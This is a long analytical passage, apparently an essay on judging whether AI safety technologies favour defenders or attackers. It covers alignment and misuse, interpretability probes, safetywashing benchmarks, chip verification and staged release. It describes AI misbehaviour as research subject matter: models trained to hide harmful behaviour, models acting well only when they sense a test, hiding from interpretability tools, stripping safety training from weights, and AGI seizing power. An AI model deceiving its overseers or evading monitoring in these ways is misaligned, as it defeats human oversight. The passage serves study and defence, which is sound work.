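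In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might try to take power from humans because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would do what the people controlling it wanted, and they might want to take power themselves. Alignment may make an elaborate plan to seize a country possible, because such a plan needs an AI that follows instructions reliably.

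Suppose a powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping control and a 1 percent chance of helping someone seize power. If better alignment cuts the first figure to 2 percent but raises the second to 5, the combined risk falls from about 11 percent to 7. If it raises the second to 12, the combined risk rises to 14 percent. The same improvement in alignment can therefore lower or raise the combined risk, depending on who gets the AI and what stops them from abusing it.

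Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment leads to misuse by definition. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests count would have no outsiders to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a conspirator's long plan. They also distinguish systems whose goals match their controllers' current goals from systems that keep following their controllers' goals as those goals change. The first kind may drift out of alignment, while the second would be more useful to a dictator because it would adapt as his plans changed.

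They think current methods do make the trade-off likely in practice. RLHF usually trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and its helpfulness and honesty make it more dangerous in the hands of anyone who gets past its harmlessness training. In constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF, an AI model provides the feedback by applying written principles. The Anthropic researchers who introduced it in 2022 acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems."

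Harmlessness is also the easiest part to remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the effect of this training a "shallow behavioral gloss," because anyone with a model's weights can overwrite it with a small amount of further training. RLHF therefore does not satisfy the technical claim as a protection against people who have the weights, since removing it takes far less work than adding it.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites an experiment with fairly small models that had never seen material useful for biological attacks. The models stayed resistant even after 10,000 steps of training on such material. This is good news for anyone worried about open models, but Ball and Hackemann consider data filtering the most fundamental form of censorship.

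Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques in a young field, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative." An AGI with a lasting goal of resisting misuse might well succeed. But customers want assistants that do as they are told, and many safety researchers want systems that people can correct. People who can correct a system could also redirect it toward something harmful.

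They are more confident about measures outside the model. Less racing between companies, independent risk assessments and clear liability for harm should reduce both kinds of risk, so they would give such measures more weight than narrow technical work. A funder who accepts this could avoid part of the classification problem by paying for audits instead of more research on making models obedient.

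### Looking inside the model

An overseer who sees only a model's answers can't easily tell whether the model behaves well in general or only when it detects signs of a test. Interpretability researchers try to solve this by examining the calculations that produce the answers. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize signs of deception in the model's internal activity, or add a pattern to that activity to make the model less likely to flatter people.

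In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues describe a case in which interpretability helped. Researchers had deliberately trained models to hide harmful behavior. Standard tests missed it, but a probe of the models' internal activity could detect it. Tests of the models' answers alone would have revealed it only if the tester had happened to find what triggered the behavior.

The method's coverage is still poor. If researchers examine 30 percent of a model's calculations and find no mechanism for deception, there could still be one in the other 70 percent. Even a convincing explanation may be incomplete. In 2023 researchers proposed an explanation of how small neural networks learn a certain kind of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both had missed part of the mechanism. Those networks were tiny compared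 with commercial models, and some interpretability tools already need thousands of hours on graphics chips for a medium-sized model.

Barez and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the most insidious danger. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe may give it more responsibility, much as robbers with bulletproof vests attempted more raids. They therefore want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and to combine interpretability with other tests. A model might also learn to hide what it is doing from interpretability tools, so a method that works today could fail on a more capable model.

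Interpretability mainly helps whoever has access to a model's internals. For a closed model that is the developer and perhaps an auditor, and for an open model it is everyone. Knowing how a model works can also help someone weaken its safeguards.

Barez and colleagues nevertheless favor open publication because it lets other researchers check results, repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. They ask authors to warn the developer before publishing the details of a weakness, and to withhold analyses that would do more harm than good. They also suggest that developers test their safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.

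Cryptographers follow a similar rule, which let outsiders test AES and expose the weakness in Dual EC. The comparison is weaker for models with published weights. A software company can send its customers a fix, but nobody can make people who have downloaded a model install one.

### What safety scores measure

A funder who wants to pay for safety without paying for more capable AI needs a way to measure the two separately. The obvious tools are benchmarks, which are standard tests that score each model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability.

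They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these they calculated the single combination of scores that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

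| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that a judge prefers (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Recognizing everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

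For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

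Sometimes the problem comes from the scoring formula. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds two terms, where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence:

average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always says it is 95 percent sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always says 60 percent. The first term is zero for both, but the second term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the more accurate model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the other. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks about five times better calibrated, even though the two are equally well calibrated.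 Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

Ren and colleagues also collected plausible arguments for and against working on each area of safety, and found that these arguments predicted the correlations poorly. This suggests that reasoning alone is an unreliable way to classify a safety technology. They also drew a stronger conclusion, that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to research. Their data support this less clearly, because the theorists worry about failures in future systems, which Ren and colleagues say current alignment benchmarks fail to capture.

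A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models do, so a funder can spend the money elsewhere. It doesn't show that the property is useless. Truthful answers, for example, are safer than false ones. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had also helped create several of the benchmarks in it, including WMDP, which Ren and colleagues judged unlikely to be a tool for safetywashing, and ETHICS, which fared badly.

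Later studies support the warning but complicate it. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model must say whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' official R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a standard knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 when Wang and colleagues scored models solely on the share of harmless records they correctly called harmless.

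The official score also rewards a model that makes no distinctions at all. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right a fraction π of the time, which gives it a score of

2π ÷ (1 + π).

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, and it beats five of the 21 models that produced usable answers.

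Wang and colleagues also found that different agent benchmarks rank the same 18 models in different orders. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which gives a higher safety score to models that complete less of a harmful task. On R-Judge it had the worst result, recognizing only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks, since the score doesn't separate refusing from failing. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks measure different things, but a buyer who treats one score as "safety" could choose a model that another buyer, using a different benchmark, rejects.

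The results also depend on the sample of models. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They also ran each model only once on each benchmark.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a method from educational testing to 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, and finds that the benchmarks measure three abilities. One is strictness, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks, tests of the same capability usually rank models similarly, but tests of the same kind of safety often don't. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlations between tests are often near zero or negative.

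A safety benchmark has to include a judgment about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor can also help someone do harm. A capability test only has to check the chemistry, but the designers of a safety test also have to make assumptions about who is asking and why, and they may disagree about both.

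### Checks and limits built into chips

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips. The United States restricts exports of the best of these chips to China, but smugglers can send them through other countries. Chip verification means checking where such chips are and what they are being used for.

A trusted server can use the speed of light to check a chip's location. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 kilometers between server and chip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least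 25 milliseconds.

The check can only prove that a chip is near, because a slow reply could mean either a distant chip or a slow network. The operator therefore needs trusted servers close to the places where chips are allowed to be. A smuggler could also defeat the check by extracting the secret key and answering from another machine, so the hardware has to make the key hard to extract.

Some other proposals would make the chip slow down or stop unless it received a new digital licence every few weeks. Others would have it keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, so that inspectors could confirm that a data center wasn't training a larger model than a treaty allowed.

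Supporters see chip verification as a safeguard against smuggling and against secret training of dangerous models. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. Better checks could also allow more exports, because officials would worry less about the chips ending up elsewhere.

China took such proposals as evidence of a threat. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have them, because hackers could exploit any built-in control, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia objects less to software that customers install by choice. In December 2025 it announced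 an optional program that lets data center owners monitor their chips, including their location.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to resist, since Chinese customers might avoid chips that an American agency could track or disable. But its security argument against remote shutdown is sound, because one stolen key could stop machines in thousands of data centers, including those that run hospitals and banks. The term "chip security" also covers location checks, which carry less of that risk because they only report where a chip is, although they still let their operator map customers' equipment.

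Whether a mechanism counts as a backdoor depends partly on who controls it. A licence built into chips would extend the power that the US government used against Fable 5 to hardware that foreign companies had bought and installed in their own buildings. Those companies would have good reason to call it a backdoor, even if American officials called it a safeguard.

Buterin's pause button is meant to avoid the dispute by treating everyone alike. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies, and each signature would work for every chip or for none, so no government could switch off only its rivals' chips. People would still have to trust those bodies and the chipmakers, and countries that don't trust them could build their own chips. The overall effect of chip controls depends on such reactions. If buyers move to suppliers without the checks, as some European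 banks turned to Brokat for stronger encryption, the countries that wanted the checks will see less than before.

The table compares these technologies, with location checks and remote limits in separate rows.

| Technology | What it protects against | Technical claim | Who else can use it | Main doubt about overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Models that do what their developers don't want | Works in ordinary use, but further training can cheaply undo much of it | Censors, and anyone in control of a powerful model | Reliable AI follows bad orders too, and may arrive sooner |
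| Interpretability | Faults that don't show in a model's answers | Promising, but covers only part of a model | People trying to weaken safeguards | Overseers may trust a model too much |
| Safety benchmarks | Buyers and regulators choosing unsafe models | Many track capability, and tests of "safety" often disagree | Companies selling ordinary progress as safety | Safety money may pay for capability |
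| Chip location checks | Smuggling | Strong for showing that a chip is near a trusted server | Governments that want to track customers | Buyers may switch to chips without checks |
| Remote limits on chips | Secret or forbidden training of AI models | Depends on protecting a few very valuable keys | Whoever holds or steals the keys | A thief or a government could shut down essential services |

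## How can a safety technology be classified before it is accelerated?

Nobody can be certain whether a safety technology will help attackers or defenders more before people start using it. But a funder can work out which claims the "defense-dominant" label depends on, ask people who are likely to disagree, and release the technology in steps that it can reverse. A reversible mistake does less harm, so the funder can act on a less certain label.

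### What funders require now

Published criteria for funding defensive technology mostly concern a project's purpose. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity grant program*, which began with a $1 million fund, strongly prefers practical defensive tools and excludes "offensive-security projects." The *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* requests each applicant's team, plan, data, budget and plans for sharing results, but has no question about how an attacker might use those results. OpenAI also expects projects to share their work for "maximal public benefit." It therefore classifies each project as defensive once, when it reviews the application, and then encourages a release that nobody can undo.

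The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety and science projects, has a different idea of defense. Its *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* invites work on AI that finds flaws by itself and on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test it. Security professionals often call such work offensive security. The same flaw-finding tool might therefore qualify as defensive at Foresight but be ineligible at OpenAI.

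Under Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), reviewers consider how much a project could reduce existential risk from AI and whether it can make real progress within one to three years. Progress over that period can show that a technology works, but not who will use it in ten years.

Some technologies are easier to classify. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* prioritizes protection that works against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. An air cleaner removes a pathogen whether or not anyone predicted it, so the funder doesn't have to guess which one an attacker would choose.

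### Questions about users, scale and complements

When reviewers disagree about a label, narrower questions can show where they disagree. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) examines what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The table applies the paper's main questions to the 2007 demonstration of how a backdoor in the random number generator Dual EC could work and to the 2012 papers on altered bird flu.

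| Question | Dual EC | Altered bird flu |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | The suspected attacker, the NSA, presumably had it | Probably not for some time |
| Could attackers use it? | Only with the secret number | Only with a good laboratory and rare skills |
| Would it help defenders look for a solution? | Yes, it warned them of the danger | Perhaps, by helping officials recognize dangerous strains |
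| Does a good solution exist? | Yes, a different generator | Partly, since new vaccines take months |
| Can the solution spread easily? | Yes, in a software update | No, people need doses one by one |

Publishing the Dual EC weakness looks like an easy decision, though the available fix didn't protect everyone. RSA Security kept Dual EC as the default in one of its products until 2013. The bird flu papers seem harder, since the advisory board split 12–6 on one of them.

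Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply copying the practice of publishing software flaws. That practice often favors defenders because a company can write a fix and send it to its customers, but there is no similar fix for people who believe AI-generated propaganda. They also suggest judging a whole line of research instead of a single paper, because each paper may add little to what attackers can already read while the series adds a great deal.

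A funder also needs to ask how the answers would change if far more people used the technology. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, improvements in finding flaws first raised the risk and then lowered it, so an answer based on today's level of use may be wrong next year.

Complements, the other things a technology needs in order to protect anyone, matter just as much. Finding software flaws protects a power plant only if somebody installs the fixes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that critical infrastructure can go years or decades without fixes, because the machines have to run without interruption or the software's developer has gone out of business. A funder might do better to pay first for a way to update such machines.

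For alignment research, a useful question is whether a method lets its user steer a model in any direction, as RLHF does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behavior stable under strange or hostile inputs, adds less to the risk of misuse. They concede that a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users.

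*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has a quicker test for weapons, based on whether they can move. A weapon fixed in one place often defends that place, although how a weapon is used matters more than how it is designed. The test also works for some software. The owner of an AI hacking agent can aim it at any network, whereas a chip's location check works only on that chip.

Broad categories can hide important differences. Linder and colleagues used their own questions to distinguish hacking requests that three standard models of cyberattacks put in the same class. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, recommends that developers test a model's defensive abilities as well as its offensive ones. A developer who tests only offensive abilities will learn how dangerous the model is, but not what defenders would lose without it.

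Sandberg thinks people anticipate harm best when it follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, physicists knew long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Sandberg expects predictions to be worse for general-purpose technologies and indirect effects, which is discouraging for much of alignment research.

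Questions of this kind also leave out any use that nobody thinks of, as happened with ransomware. Reviewers should check their answers against data where they can, because Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which safety benchmarks correlated with general capability.

### Reviewers and markets

Experts can miss a technology's importance entirely. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that officials told Ufimtsev the work had no significant military or economic value, and that military censors, whose job was to look for military uses, let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

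Adding reviewers improves a classification only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer classifies technologies correctly 80 percent of the time, a majority of three independent reviewers will be right about 90 percent of the time, and a majority of nine about 98 percent. But if they all share an assumption that misleads them in one case out of ten, the majority will be right at most 90 percent of the time, however many reviewers there are.

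Nielsen recommends independent evaluations from diverse sources, and Ball and Hackemann's work supports this by showing how much a judgment depends on its starting point. They judged alignment methods with a censor in mind, whereas most alignment researchers think first of a misbehaving model. A funder could recruit one reviewer who worries about faulty AI and another who worries about the people in charge of it. If the two disagree, the funder at least learns which claim to investigate.

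Nielsen also wonders whether prediction markets could help. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example $1, if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30 percent chance. Traders can profit by correcting other people's mistakes, and the price can move within minutes of bad news, while a review panel might not meet for months.

Prediction markets need events that somebody can check. Traders could bet on whether attackers will exploit more than 2 percent of the flaws that a tool finds within a year. They couldn't settle a bet on whether the tool reduces total harm, because nobody can observe the same world without the tool. Interest also distorts the prices of long forecasts, because traders could earn it on their money elsewhere. At 5 percent interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only about 61 cents today, so its price understates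 the probability. Traders also couldn't collect on a bet about a catastrophe that destroys the market.

### Dual-use statements in papers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of whether its method would help malicious or irresponsible people misuse AI. Some papers already have one. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a way of training reasoning models to be safe, lists cheaper safety training as a benefit, and dual use, refusals of harmless requests and a false sense of security as possible harms.

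The paper also reproduces a checklist from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Under it, authors should consider harm from misuse, from errors, and from a technology that works as intended. People easily forget the last kind. In the earlier example, bulletproof vests that worked as intended could double deaths.

Statements about misuse often lead to little action. Happe and Cito (2025, revised 2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computers. Their developers generally presented the agents as a way to test defenses, and 72 percent of the papers mentioned easing the shortage of human testers or widening access to security testing as a benefit.

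| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment, such as an isolated network | 49 | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse | 31 | 57% |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 | 31% |
| A concrete step against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits | 4 | 7% |
| More misuse as AI models improve | 2 | 4% |

The researchers mostly protected their own laboratories, and half of the papers released the agent's code or printed its attack instructions. A paper may leave out precautions that its authors took, so these figures measure reporting more than conduct. A dual-use statement can still show a funder that the authors thought about misuse, but not whether they judged it correctly, and they have an interest in a favorable answer.

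The last row matters most for anyone relying on an old label. These agents become more dangerous whenever someone connects them to a better AI model, even if the agents themselves don't change. A statement written once, at publication, will miss this unless its authors anticipate better models.

Security conferences have begun to require more from authors. USENIX Security 2026 requires them to identify everyone their work affects, weigh the harms, explain their decision to proceed, and list either their precautions or the remaining risks. USENIX Security and five other conferences can reject papers that break their ethics rules. Most of the papers in the audit predate these requirements.

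### Releasing a technology in steps

OpenAI tried a gradual release with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. In February 2019 it released only a small version because it feared misuse. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. Respondents gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so the last increase in credibility looked small. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse.

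These measurements were useful for deciding about GPT-2, but they couldn't show what much better successors would do. Gradual release also detects only harms that appear quickly and visibly, so it would not have caught the dangers of asbestos.

Measurement works best if the developer decides beforehand what to count, whom to compare and which result would stop the release. Mosk's comparison of companies with and without early access to Mythos is a good model for the counting and comparing, although he made it afterward and as an outsider.

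A bad result is much less useful if the developer can't return to the previous step. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain that the opportunities for misuse depend on the kind of access people have.

| What outsiders get | What they can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted model | Try jailbreaks | Yes |
| Permission to retrain a hosted model | Also change its behavior through training | Yes |
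| The model's weights | Also remove its safety training and alter its internal activity | No |
| A paper explaining a method | Apply the method to any model they control | No |

The developer of a hosted model can close an account, or change a safeguard for everyone at once as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Someone who publishes a paper or a model's weights can issue a correction or delete the original, but can't make anyone discard a copy.

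Withdrawing hosted access to a model is effective only while nobody else has an equivalent model. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the original. Withdrawing access also can't undo what people have already done with a model's answers.

Funders, too, can take reversible steps. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers computing power and workspace as well as grants. A funder can stop providing computing power or workspace if a project starts to look harmful.

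### How sure does a funder have to be?

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading dual-use technology widely if it favors defense, and restricting it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. That rule is easy to follow when the classification is certain, but a funder who is unsure has to compare the benefit of being right with the harm of being wrong.

Call the benefit B, the harm H and the probability that the label is right p. Accelerating the technology pays on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that

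p > H ÷ (B + H).

If the harm would be four times the benefit, the funder needs to be more than 80 percent sure. If the funder can notice a mistake early enough to avoid three quarters of the harm, the remaining harm equals the benefit, and the threshold drops to 50 percent.

Caution usually makes people who need a technology wait for it. Suppose a safety tool would prevent $10 million of damage if its "defense-dominant" label is right and cause $40 million of damage if the label is wrong. A gradual release would limit the damage from a wrong label to $10 million, but it would also reduce the benefit of a right one by a fifth, to $8 million. The table shows the average result of each choice.

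| Probability that the label is right | Immediate open release | Gradual, reversible release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$15 million | −$1 million |
| 60% | −$10 million | +$0.8 million |
| 75% | −$2.5 million | +$3.5 million |
| 90% | +$5 million | +$6.2 million |
| 95% | +$7.5 million | +$7.1 million |
| 99% | +$9.5 million | +$7.8 million |

Below about 56 percent, the funder should do neither. Gradual release is better between about 56 and 94 percent, and above that the delay does more harm than good.

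The calculation helps less with catastrophes. If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the funder needs to be 99.9 percent sure, and avoiding three quarters of the harm lowers that only to 99.6 percent. No review panel can reliably tell those figures apart. But if the technology could prevent a catastrophe, the benefit might also be enormous, which would lower the threshold again.

Labels also go out of date. If a correct label has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A technology might do $1 million of good in each year that its label holds, and $4 million of harm in each year after it fails, including the year of the failure. Over ten years, the label would hold for 7.6 years on average, so the technology would do $7.6 million of good and $9.5 million of harm, an average net loss of $1.9 million, even though the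 label was right at the start.

If a funder reviews the "defense-dominant" label every year and can withdraw the technology, harm occurs only in the year the label fails. The chance that it fails within ten years is 40 percent, so the expected harm falls to $1.6 million and the average result becomes a gain of $6 million.

The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the real rate varies widely. The judgment that AES resists attack has held for 25 years, while the Glasswing companies' head start lasted about five months. Nielsen advises regular re-evaluation but doesn't say how often. For AI safety technologies, it would make sense to review the label whenever a much better model appears, since a yearly review could easily come too late.

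### The costs of caution

Buterin objects to slowing technology down because growth has done people so much good that delaying it would do immense harm. Delaying protective technologies can be especially harmful. Sandberg observes that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

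This is a strong argument against delay when the label is nearly certain, as the bottom rows of the table show, but a weaker one when the evidence is mixed. The ability to stop may also have few drawbacks until somebody uses it. Buterin expects that merely having his pause button, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent, would do developers little harm.

Encryption is a more troubling example for advocates of reversible release, because the power to withdraw a harmful technology can also be used to withdraw a beneficial one. If Zimmermann had offered PGP only as a hosted service, officials could have shut it down in the 1990s, and they would probably have considered this a sensible correction. Copies on thousands of computers made a shutdown impossible, and many people are now glad of it.

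One reply is that the case for encryption was unusually strong. Anyone could test the ciphers that PGP used, so the technical claim was close to certain, although the claims about who gains and about overall risk were not. Few AI safety technologies have had comparable testing. The openness of the ciphers also meant that nobody could keep them from ransomware gangs. People judge the release of encryption knowing how it turned out, and one good outcome doesn't show that irreversible releases usually turn out well.

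But the objection is right that it is dangerous to give one person or government the power to withdraw a technology, as the order to cut off Fable 5 showed. Developers and governments can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a withdrawal and requiring several independent bodies to agree to it.

They can also make restrictions expire unless someone gives a reason to renew them. Anthropic's new deadlines for publishing software flaws work roughly this way.
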